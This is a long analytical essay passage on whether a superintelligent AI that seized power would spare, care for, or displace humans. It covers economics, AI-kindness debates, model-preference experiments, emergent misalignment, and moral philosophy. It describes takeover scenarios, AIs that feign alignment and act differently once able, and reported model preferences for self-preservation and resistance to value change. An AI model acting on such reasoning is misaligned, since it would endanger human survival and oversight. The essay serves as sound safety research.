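Thompson also considers an AI that is self-sufficient and indifferent to human goods. It would have little reason to steal, but its industry could still do people great harm. He suggests that people might pay the AI to do less damage, drawing on the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that victims of a harm can sometimes bargain with whoever causes it. Such a bargain works only if it is cheap enough to negotiate and enforce. Thompson adds that the argument applies even to large-scale harms, because greater harm gives people more reason to find a way to pay.

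Even with a strong incentive to pay the AI, people would have little to offer it. By assumption, it has no use for anything they make, and it could take their land and minerals. Their money could only buy goods that it doesn't want or can make for itself, and a promise of future labour is worth no more to it than the labour itself. A promise not to rebel might let it use fewer guards, but that gain is small compared with the loss from a month's delay, which the previous section estimated at a quarter of a galaxy.

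Even if people found something to offer a singleton, no court could make it keep its side of the agreement.

A human ruler might want things that force tends to spoil, such as affection, sincere admiration or the company of old friends, so some people would have something to bargain with. How much this protected anyone else would depend on the ruler's temperament.

### No reason to overwork anybody

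A ruler who no longer needed human labour would also lose a common reason to mistreat people. Olson's settled bandit extracts the largest surplus he can from everything in his territory, including human labour. Olson thinks autocrats' appetite for military power, prestige and territory burdens their subjects more than palaces do, and he notes that satisfying the Soviet Union's dictators took a large share of its total output. A ruler with robot soldiers and automated factories could pursue all of these ambitions without drafting anyone or raising work quotas.

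Slave owners and managers of forced-labour camps used hunger and violence to make people work. When nobody wants that work, their main reason for violence no longer applies, and neither does Thompson's argument against torture, that it lowers output. A ruler who feared the population or enjoyed its suffering could still use terror.

When labour loses its value, the ruler loses an economic reason both to keep people alive and to work them hard. This is mostly good for people whom the ruler would keep alive anyway out of some small concern, but fatal for those kept alive only for their work.

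### States that live from oil

Governments funded mainly by oil give a rough test of both effects, because their revenue depends much less on their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. In the usual definition, foreigners pay the government for the resource, only a few people help produce the income, and most of the population only distributes or spends it.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research on how these states behave. From the 1970s onwards, Middle East scholars argued that a government which doesn't need to tax its people is less accountable to them. Later statistical studies mostly support this. Ross compares 114 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960, or in their first year of independence if that came later. The more oil income a country had, the less of the following period it spent as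 a democracy, and no country with a high oil and gas income has successfully become democratic since 1960. Ross also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative, nontrivial and robust effect on democracy. He notes that researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

Haber and Menaldo are the best-known dissenters. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) argues that earlier studies covered too few years and could not rule out lasting differences between countries that affected both their reliance on resources and their politics. Using data going back to 1800, they found no curse. *The big oil change* (2014) re-examines their data and concludes that they might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that a pronounced curse has existed since about 1980. It attributes this change to governments in developing countries capturing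 the oil income during the 1970s. This timing fits the theory well, since oil would free a ruler from his subjects only when the money reached him.

The evidence on violence is more worrying. *A political economy of human rights* argues that a government loses less by repressing its citizens when it doesn't rely on them for revenue. In its cross-national tests, widespread repression was more likely where governments had other sources of income. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) combines a model of conflict with data on countries and ethnic groups. The model predicts that mass killings are most likely where income from natural resources is large, society is polarised, institutions constrain how the groups can share that income, and labour productivity is low. The data confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds, among other factors. In Olson's terms, a ruler who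 kills unproductive people loses little tax revenue and leaves fewer people to claim a share of the oil.

Even so, these rulers had enemies. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes and Political Stability* models rulers who spend money on buying votes, bullying or repression to keep challengers away. It finds that sudden resource income makes moderately entrenched autocracies significantly more autocratic but has virtually no effect on deeply entrenched ones. A singleton would be more entrenched than any autocracy in the data, so it would have little to gain from this kind of repression.

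Some oil states also treat their citizens well. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points to Norway, Canada and Denmark, which remained stable democracies, and to Latin America, where dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without it. But voters and political movements in these countries could still remove a government, which people under a singleton could not do. The Gulf monarchies may be a closer parallel. Kuwait and Qatar do not tax wages, and their citizens live comfortably with little power over the state. Migrants, whose labour the economy does need, do much of the hardest work.

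Real oil states still depend on soldiers, engineers and foreign customers, and must consider how other governments will react. A singleton would have none of these constraints. The data therefore probably understate how completely an unneeded population would lose political influence, and may overstate how much repression it would suffer under a secure ruler. They are least reassuring about survival, because the link between mass killing and unproductive labour is the one we would expect from Olson's reasoning.

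### Watching people or killing them

Soares argues that a superintelligence would have a security reason to kill even humans who couldn't do anything useful, because they might still build a rival superintelligence. Killing everybody sounds much easier to him than monitoring the whole population closely enough to find and stop every attempt, especially since people would try to evade the monitoring.

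In a comment, Shulman answered that superintelligent guards would use little energy. They would be copies of AI and robotic systems the ruler already used everywhere else, and they could also serve as support staff for the humans' habitat and run its technical infrastructure. Suppose each person had ten guards, each using 100 watts, as much as a human body. Guarding eight billion people would then take eight trillion watts, which is less than humanity uses today and about two parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output.

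The ruler's task would also be easier than Soares suggests. Building a superintelligence takes advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so a ruler that controlled both would not need to know what everyone was thinking. Shulman's estimate seems roughly right once the ruler controls every laboratory and power station. How many people would die during the seizure is a separate question.

Soares is still right that killing people would take fewer resources than guarding them forever. A ruler that gave human survival no weight would have no reason to provide even one guard, but a ruler with minimal concern could easily provide ten per person. The guarded population could be comfortable, but it would be unable to do advanced computing research or anything else that might one day threaten the ruler. Shulman's arrangement would therefore protect people's lives but take away their remaining influence.

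A human who ruled through an obedient superintelligence would have more to fear from people than an AI ruler would, because a rival could take command of that system instead of building another. Ordinary people far away could hardly attempt that, so the ruler would probably suspect relatives, colleagues and the engineers who maintained the system.

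## Whether it might care about humans a little

An AI ruler would not need to care much about humans to spare them. If protecting the Earth delayed its expansion by a month, a weight of one part in 60 billion on their survival would be enough. Paul Christiano thinks it quite plausible that an AI would care that much. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt it, mainly because they expect an AI with a vaguely humane preference to satisfy it with something other than people as they are.

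### One observed case

Christiano defines kindness narrowly, as caring that weak agents who already exist get what they want. He measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping them. A person who is kind in this sense wants existing cows to get what they want, whereas someone who only likes how cows look might be just as happy with better-looking artificial ones. Christiano argues that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting whatever weak creatures exist.

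He takes Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on humans. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and he estimates that they are more than a million times kinder than that. One case can't show that kindness is common, but anyone confident that AIs will be so much less kind needs a specific reason to think humans are unusual. In Soares's paraphrase of the argument, we might start with a 50% chance that concern for the weak would arise again, since it has arisen once. Arguments about the peculiar history of humans could lower this to 10%, but hardly to 0.1%, because even a very weak preference would be enough.

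Christiano adds that the messier an agent's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. Suppose an AI has n minor preferences that arose independently, and each has a probability p of being a suitable concern for living people. The chance that it has at least one such concern is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Much of the dispute is about the size of p. With a thousand preferences, the chance is about 63% if p is one in a thousand, but 0.1% if p is one in a million.

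Humans' treatment of weaker creatures is also less comforting than it looks from the millionth alone. One commenter on the exchange pointed out that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. This is consistent with Christiano's position, since he says that people kill cows because it meaningfully helps them achieve other goals, and that they would not do it for an arbitrarily insignificant reason. So the human case is encouraging only about rulers that would gain very little by killing. A singleton that mainly wanted distant galaxies might be one of them, but an AI that had a use for human bodies, or for this planet, would have a meaningful reason to kill humans, as people do with cows.

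### Whether kindness was an accident

Yudkowsky answers that human kindness came from a series of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours but were not clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship. They lived mostly among allies, and they understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Later they acquired religions and a belief in objective morality. An AI would have none of this history. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky would give aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AIs trained by current methods almost no chance.

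Christiano thinks the list is evidence against its author's conclusion. If many separate things each push a species towards kindness, kindness can't be very strange. Independent influences that add together also tend to average out, just as the total of ten dice varies proportionally less than the roll of one die. If a species had ten different accidents in its past, some of them would probably have made it kinder. Machine learning has similar influences, since developers train systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for seeming kind.

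It would be cheating to pick a trait because humans have it, such as the love of art (Christiano's example), and then predict that AIs will have it too. Kindness is different because any species, even an unkind one, would want to know whether a powerful AI it was about to build would be kind to it. People would ask this whether or not they were kind themselves, so humans are a fair sample, though a sample of one.

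He also rejects the idea that kindness is a flaw caused by having to fit the plan for a brain into a small genome. Humans can tell the strong from the weak, and relatives from strangers, yet they care a little about all of them. Trained networks have their own imperfections, and nobody has shown that these are less likely to produce kindness.

The argument he finds most compelling concerns timing. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very bright, and if it had kept optimising them as they grew clever, their kindness might have disappeared. AI developers keep optimising their systems as they grow more capable. Christiano thinks this matters only if kindness lowers a system's score in training, but he agrees that long enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it. His confidence therefore depends partly on what the last stages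 of training reward, which nobody knows yet.

### Ways of caring that go wrong

Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, there would be a decent chance that they would enjoy their future. A trillionth of the usable matter within reach would be about 300 million times the mass of the Sun, by Ord's estimate. But Soares doubts that an AI would spend those resources in precisely the right way.

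Soares imagines an AI that satisfies the preferences of weak agents by granting their wishes. Only the most careful and conscientious people might manage to make wishes that left them alive and well. Satisfying a baby's preferences is harder, because the baby has no view on whether it should grow up, though the adult it would become would have wanted to. An AI could answer such questions in a way that people would endorse, but only if it was trying to find out what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Writers on AI call this a person's extrapolated volition. Soares thinks that caring about it is a small part of the range of possible ways to care about what people want.

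He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend five dollars to let all the fish in the sea have what they want, but not if the same five dollars could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. He guesses that humans who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship before granting its wishes. An agent can value something, he notes, and still spend nothing on it if something very similar appeals to it more.

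Under the decision rule, a ruler keeps people alive if the weight w it puts on them is greater than the cost c. But suppose the ruler could use the same resources to replace or alter them, and put a weight of w′ on the new population. It would then replace or alter people whenever w′ was greater than w, even if w was thousands of times greater than c. So a small concern protects people as they are only if the ruler doesn't prefer something similar.

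Christiano replies that ordinary kind people don't behave like this. If they are trying to help some creatures and the creatures hate the help, they try something else. He imagines a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One member predicts that humans will probably leave them a trillionth of the universe, and another predicts that humans will have such strong opinions about their society that the result will be as bad as murder. He finds the second prediction far-fetched. He argues that respecting people's autonomy and what they say they want would be enough to avoid killing them, without having to work out their extrapolated volition.

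This is a good answer to disasters that people could see coming and object to, but it is weaker against slow ones, which could happen even if the ruler asked permission every time. Soares pictures creatures whose preferences are not very consistent, who agree to each step of a long series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compares this to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to the philosophies they hold at that age.

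The exchange shifted Soares's view slightly, and he came to think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI would keep existing people alive but warp them in some direction it prefers. On this view, people are slightly more likely to survive but no more likely to have a tolerable life.

### A humanity edited to taste

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the same worry in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they imagine an AI that acquires drives a bit like curiosity and conservationism. Observers might call it partly humane. Once superintelligent, it might preserve humanity, but only after editing it to be more palatable. Human conservationists might do much the same to nature if they could, removing mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony.

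They then suppose that the AI picks up the preference we would want it to have, for "free people getting what they want", and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. That phrase can be read in many ways. The table lists several of their examples, with a judgement of how people would fare in each on survival, tolerable life and influence.

| What the AI does | Survival | Tolerable life | Say over the future |
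|---|---|---|---|
| Grants anyone's wish, within a small budget | Ends when somebody wishes for humanity's destruction | Until then | Very large and very short |
| Separates people and gives each limited wishes | Yes | Only for the cautious | Over one's own life |
| Satisfies cruel preferences as well as kind ones | Yes | Not for the victims | Some |
| Governs for ever by the values of the 2020s | Yes | Probably, at first | None |
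| Lets people develop, but steers them its own way | Yes | Perhaps, by altered standards | None that is really theirs |
| Uploads everyone and leaves them alone | As uploads | Depends on who masters the system first | A permanent dictatorship is possible |

If Anyone Builds It offers these to illustrate how wide the range of possibilities is, but expects that an AI would never start down this path. The list is lopsided as a set of worries because it leaves out the many ways of caring that would be merely dull or a little patronising. But it shows why survival is the easiest of the three to secure, since nearly every reading in the table keeps people alive and only some keep them well.

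One commenter asked why an AI that picked up a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also pick up a trillionth of enjoying its enemies' suffering, or of enjoying arbitrary power. Christiano thinks machine learning is much less likely than evolution to produce spite, because a system gains nothing from it in training. The commenter replied that spite might come from training AIs against each other, or from a clumsy attempt to teach them justice. If decent and malicious preferences were equally common, an AI with more preferences would be more likely to have both. If an AI had on average one preference of each kind, arising at random, the chance that it had a decent one and no malicious one would be about 23%. With an average of three of each, it would be under 5%. Christiano's messiness argument therefore depends on malice being much rarer than kindness, and he has given a reason to think so but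 no measurement.

### Where the concern could come from, and where it could go

Today's most capable chatbots begin as language models, which learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing and so learn to imitate both kind and cruel people. Developers then use human ratings to train them to give answers that people find helpful and harmless. Several commenters on the Christiano exchange argued that a superintelligence descended from such a system would start with motives closer to human ones than a mind drawn at random would, which makes it more likely to care about humans a little.

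*If Anyone Builds It* doubts that AIs will acquire a little of every preference they read about, as humans may do because of peer pressure and a tribal past. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, also describes the wish to preserve nature as a contingent human drive that an AI is unlikely to share.

Even if an AI came to care about humans a little, it could lose that concern. Further training could weaken it, as Christiano concedes, and so could competition among AIs, since those that used no resources on humans would grow a little faster. Ryan Greenblatt answered that a patient AI could put its own power first while the competition lasted and act on its kindness afterwards, so competition need not select against kindness. His answer fails if the competition makes the planet uninhabitable before anybody wins.

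Further reasoning might also end the ruler's concern for humans. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the exchange, expects "kindness to existing weak agents" to stop making sense as a concept once a mind understands the world much better. He compares it to ancient people's concern for the gods in the sky. Modern people lost that concern because they stopped believing that the word "gods" referred to anything, and a superintelligence might come to think the same about what a human "wants". Greenblatt replied that this seems to imply that humans, after enough reflection, would choose their own extinction in favour of some better use of the resources, which he finds implausible. His reply is convincing about humans, but they have a stake in their own survival that an AI lacks. Whether reasoning would instead strengthen an AI's concern is a separate question.

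### How current models choose between lives

Researchers have begun to measure what language models prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose the one they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

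P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1 and x is ahead by one unit, a model picks x about 76% of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern better. Their choices formed a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. In open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

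To compare lives, the researchers fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives of each kind, then calculated how many lives of one kind were worth one of another. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans, although it might deny these preferences if asked directly.

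The logarithm makes these ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If two kinds of life have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a, so a modest difference in utility becomes a large ratio. Taken literally, the curve also implies that utility rises more from one survivor to a million than from a million to eight billion. There is little reason to expect a fitted curve to hold that far out, but a ruler with such values might be content with a small population.

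The figures are ugly but not near zero. A model that values an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one still gives it a weight far greater than one part in 60 billion. Larger models were also more averse to an AI gaining coercive power. They were more averse to having their values changed too, which would help preserve any concern they had, along with any faults.

Later work has made the numbers look less reliable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated a smaller version with five models and 50 outcomes. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no setting at all. The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and for the median pair of outcomes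 the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings within human life and self-preservation were among the least stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script and for none otherwise.

Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more consistent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements step by step to see whether a model's preferences carried over to new cases, and found that the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini was more coherent (74.3%) than GPT-5.4 (58.6%). *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the original method on seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but the preferences did not turn into incentives that changed behaviour.

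In a stricter test, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. More capable models chose more consistently, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues, and were more averse to tedious work. All 20 preferred questions they could answer helpfully, and the models tended to favour people who sounded distressed. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the person would not want to hear, choosing the other question about 86% of the time, other things being equal.

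This result is mixed for the remaining humans. It looks something like a wish to help combined with a reluctance to upset anyone, and a ruler with both could easily keep people contented and misinformed. But the experiment tested tasks, not human lives, and no model could give up anything larger than a dull assignment.

### A little bad training goes a long way

Other experiments show how easily a model's apparent concern for people can change. In 2025 researchers gave finished models further training, called fine-tuning, on computer code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the same code was labelled as material for a security course. The models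 seem to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

Training on careless advice can have a similar effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning, but gave them 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Pushing its internal activity back towards honesty only reduced this to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

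*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that, before any fine-tuning, a small set of directions in the model's internal activity already linked bad behaviour in four unrelated fields, as if the model had a villain among the characters it could play. When the researchers blocked these directions during fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to as high as 45.4%.

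Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will become misaligned. The percentages need some caution, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when different judges score identical answers, and that the usual measure can't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. It adds that researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so far.

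These results bear on Christiano's messiness argument, which is strongest when an AI has many independent preferences. If concern for people belongs to a single character that the model can drop, even a thousand kind preferences may amount to only one chance of kindness, because all of them could disappear together. The same link could also help people, because good training in a few areas might spread just as widely. The misaligned models still gave acceptable answers most of the time, but answering well 60% of the time does not commit an AI to giving humans 60% of anything.

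### From a chatbot to a ruler

The experiments support Christiano on one point. Systems trained on human writing come to rank saving lives above money, and this holds across different models. That is evidence against the view that machine learning would produce minds with no trace of human priorities.

These tests are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence that has already taken power. The models were all answering questions, and their developers had rewarded them for seeming kind. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time today is not necessarily 95% nice, and that it may act differently once it can reshape the world. A superintelligence would also have gone through far more training than any model in these tests.

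An AI that seized power against its developers' wishes would not be a typical product of their training, since something in that training would already have gone wrong. Commenters on the debate traced much of the disagreement to differing views of what would have gone wrong. If the AI had learned a distorted version of what its developers wanted, some concern for people would probably survive. If it had only pretended to share their aims while pursuing unrelated ones, its kindness in tests would have been part of the pretence. Current experiments can't settle which case is more likely for a system that understands it is being tested.

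This difficulty doesn't arise with a human ruler, because Christiano's evidence is about humans. But as one reader of the exchange objected, people have often shown no kindness at all to those outside their group.

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. His estimate covers cases where AIs care a little about humans but fail to coordinate, where wars break out during the takeover, and where AIs' preferences about humans conflict with human survival. He thinks an AI's reasons for cooperating with agents it will never meet would probably do more to save people than kindness would.

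## Would superior moral reasoning lead it to protect humans

A ruler whose training gave it no concern for humans might still acquire some by thinking. People sometimes change their minds about right and wrong after hearing a good argument, and a superintelligence could follow any argument that people can. The hope that this would protect the remaining humans rests on four premises:

1. Some ways of acting are right and others are wrong, whatever anybody happens to want.
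2. A superintelligence would find out which are right.
3. Finding out would move it to act accordingly.
4. Acting rightly would mean treating the remaining humans well.

If all four premises are true, an AI ruler would treat people well whatever goals it started with. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together only a 41% chance.

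### Whether there is anything to find

Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist, and no known experiment would settle the question. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, the computer scientist Wei Dai lists six positions he finds plausible. The last column of the table adds what each would mean for an AI ruler.

| Position | Wei Dai's label | What an AI ruler would probably value |
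|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most advanced minds discover and adopt them | Realist and internalist | What other advanced minds value |
| There are such facts, but they move only a part of each mind, which compromises with the other parts | Realist and externalist | Its own goals, plus some moral ones |
| There are no such facts, but there is a correct way to turn emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences | Relativist | Whatever follows from its starting point |
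| There is no correct way, but each mind's reflection settles on one answer | Subjectivist | Whatever its own psychology leads it to |
| Reflection can end almost anywhere, depending even on whether you drank coffee beforehand | Moral anti-realist | Hard to predict |
| There are no facts even about what is rational | Normative anti-realist | Hard to predict |

Only the two realist positions support the hopeful argument. Even on the internalist one, Wei Dai expects a few AIs whose only goal is to make paperclips to arise, and to remain a minor presence or be taken over by more sophisticated minds. That would not help people ruled by one of these AIs, because no stronger mind would be close enough to take over a singleton.

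The externalist position is more encouraging than it first looks, because moral concerns would not have to decide everything the ruler does. If they governed a millionth of its resources, that would be far more than the one part in 60 billion that a month's delay would use up. The ruler could then protect the Earth, provided that morality favoured doing so.

Yudkowsky replied beneath the list that his own view falls between the relativist and subjectivist positions. He thinks we already know enough to reject the idea that some fact would motivate every possible mind that learned it. On his account, people who believe in such facts mistake the way a fact motivates them for a property of the fact itself.

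### Whether a superintelligence would look

If moral truths exist, it would be odd for a mind better than ours at nearly every intellectual task to be worse at ethics. It is less certain that such a mind would ever question its own goals.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think superior moral reasoning would lead a superintelligent ruler to protect humans. They distinguish general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, from instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence. But an AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence, because it would have to step back from its task and see the wider situation. They see no reason why a mind that could do this would not also examine its goals.

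Müller and Cannon imagine a successor to AlphaGo that cares only about winning at Go. In the usual story of AI catastrophe, this program could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that stabbing its opponent would hurt her or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. Even a person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reconsider that goal.

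They are probably right that no such barrier exists. A superintelligence trained on human writing would know every published moral argument, but it could have moral thoughts without changing its goals. The Go program might recognise that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, treat this only as a fact about human honour, and bribe its opponent anyway. Dung points out in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis must hold that moral knowledge constrains a system's final goals, not just that the system can reflect on them.

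Agents generally have reason to protect their goals from change, so an AI that expected studying ethics to change its goals would serve its current ones better by avoiding the subject. A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog points out that even if all rational agents with conscious goals and plans came to want the same things, a short-sighted machine could be superhumanly good at getting what it wanted without being such an agent.

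None of this shows that an amoral superintelligence is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for showing that such a mind could exist and then assuming that developers will probably build one.

### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such beliefs must motivate people at all. Internalists think a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation, so a person who truly believes that stealing is wrong is at least a little more averse to it. Externalists think someone could believe stealing is wrong without being any more averse to it.

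The dispute goes back to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that a belief can't move anybody to act unless they also have a desire, such as the desire to be good. Kant held that a more rational being would understand morality better and be more strongly moved by it. If Kant was right, a superintelligent ruler might be a better person than any human, but if Hume was right, it could understand ethics better than anyone and have no desire to act on it.

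Müller and Cannon accept that an AI might see that its goals were wrong and still have no motive to change them. They doubt that such an AI would be dangerous, because it might lack motivation altogether. This reply seems weak, since an AI that morality doesn't motivate could still be strongly motivated by another goal, such as making paperclips.

Internalism, the view that moral beliefs always motivate, would not be enough to protect people either. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, argues that if internalism is true, people may prefer not to acquire inconvenient moral beliefs, much as they avoid a lecture about donating to charity. If it is false, a whole society could arrive at the right moral view and fail to act on it. The same would be true of an AI, which could also control what it studied far more precisely than we can.

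### Petersen's paperclip maker

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show how a machine could become moral without at first wanting to be good. He starts with the difficulty of specifying a goal. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a simulated world count. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was.

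But learning a final goal looks impossible. If the AI corrects its goal by some standard, then satisfying that standard was its real goal, and if it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen proposes coherence as a solution. The AI would look for the version of its goal that best fits everything else it believes and wants. This standard is definite enough to guide its reasoning, but too formal to be a goal itself.

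Coherence alone does not make an agent decent, and Petersen repeats the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. So he adds an argument about personal identity, that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its later selves. He illustrates it with Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when the day comes, so she works against her later self by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

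Software can copy and rewrite itself, so an AI would find no sharp line between its later selves and its descendants. Petersen argues that it would find none between its earlier versions and its designers either. To work out what its goal really was, it would ask what its designers were trying to achieve, and it would see that they wanted paperclips that somebody could use. The designers' aims grew out of other people's aims, so the AI would end up reconciling everyone's goals with one another, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

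The weakest step is assuming that an AI that understands where a goal came from will adopt the purpose behind it. People know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it led to children, and many use contraception without guilt. An AI could understand its makers' intentions just as well and feel no more bound by them.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%. His argument has roughly six steps, and six independent steps that are each 82% likely to be true have about a 30% chance of all being true. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely, such as making clips of one exact alloy, shape and size. He writes that we would still be in serious trouble if such a goal is enough for a superintelligence.

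His version of ethics would protect the remaining humans well at first, because it starts from what people want, and nearly all of them want to live. It would protect them less if the ruler later created trillions of other minds whose goals also counted.

### Minds that would make better use of the Earth

If the ruler finds the moral truth and acts on it, it might conclude that humans should make way for something better. Müller and Cannon think some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them, though it might bring about extinction without harming anybody. Some people already welcome such a future. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must be recognisably human, with a "worthy successor" view, on which great futures must be radically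 different from humanity today, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain why a moral theory might prefer the successors. They assume that suitably designed computer programs could be conscious, and define a super-beneficiary as a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Nozick used it as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom think that advanced technology could make one possible in several ways.

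A digital mind would need no farmland, heating or hospitals. Programmers might free it from boredom and from the tolerance that dulls our pleasures, and give it pleasures more intense than any we can feel. Evolution would have favoured pain that is stronger than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, while no single meal helps it reproduce by as much. An engineer could make the two equal. On theories that equate wellbeing with getting what you want, high wellbeing would be even easier to produce, since a designer could build a mind whose strongest desire is already satisfied, such as a desire that the universe contain at least fourteen stars.

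Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that human brains are the ideal size for producing wellbeing, since that would be something of a coincidence. If wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, many tiny minds would be best, and if it grows faster, a few gigantic ones would be.

They imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If we count only the 100 watts a human body uses, each digital mind would need about 0.8 watts. The sunlight that reaches the Earth could then support about 2 × 10¹⁷ of them, or roughly 25 million for every person now alive.

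Simple utilitarianism is the theory that we should bring about the greatest total wellbeing. Shulman and Bostrom write that, under this theory, once super-beneficiaries exist, we ought to give them everything and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful.

This ruler cares about human wellbeing, but it would always get more wellbeing by using the same resources for other minds. In the earlier decision rule, the weight w that it puts on keeping humans alive is therefore lower than the cost c, however small c is. The ruler might even mind a delay more than a selfish ruler would. A selfish ruler that wanted galaxies and was slightly fond of people would hardly notice losing part of one galaxy. But one star like the Sun could run about 5 × 10²⁶ of these digital minds, so a sincere utilitarian would see the delay as losing a vast number of happy lives to preserve eight billion.

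Theories that most people find more moderate could also leave humans badly off. Suppose a government pays every person the same basic income, and digital minds count as people and copy themselves quickly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the payment would have to fall until no human could live on it. If the government instead paid whoever would benefit most, it would buy a year of life for a digital mind before it bought a day for a human. Under majority rule, humans would have about one vote in 25 million if the minds powered by the Earth's sunlight could all vote. So a ruler could believe in democracy and still leave humans with practically no say over their future.

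*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two claims, that a single digital mind could gain more than a human and that a vast number of them could gain more in total. The objection is fair, and the distinction matters in practice. A ruler that refused to add up small benefits to many individuals could disregard how many digital minds there were, but it would still have to consider a single digital mind whose moral claim was stronger than any human's.

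### Rights and people who already exist

Many moral theories forbid killing people to make room for others, however happy the others would be. A ruler that respected a right not to be killed would have to keep its factories from overheating the Earth, because the heat would kill people. Shulman and Bostrom add that deontological theories, which judge actions by duties and rights more than by results, usually treat giving away your own possessions as admirable but optional, and taking other people's as wrong. Under such theories, people could keep their property while the ruler used empty galaxies as it liked.

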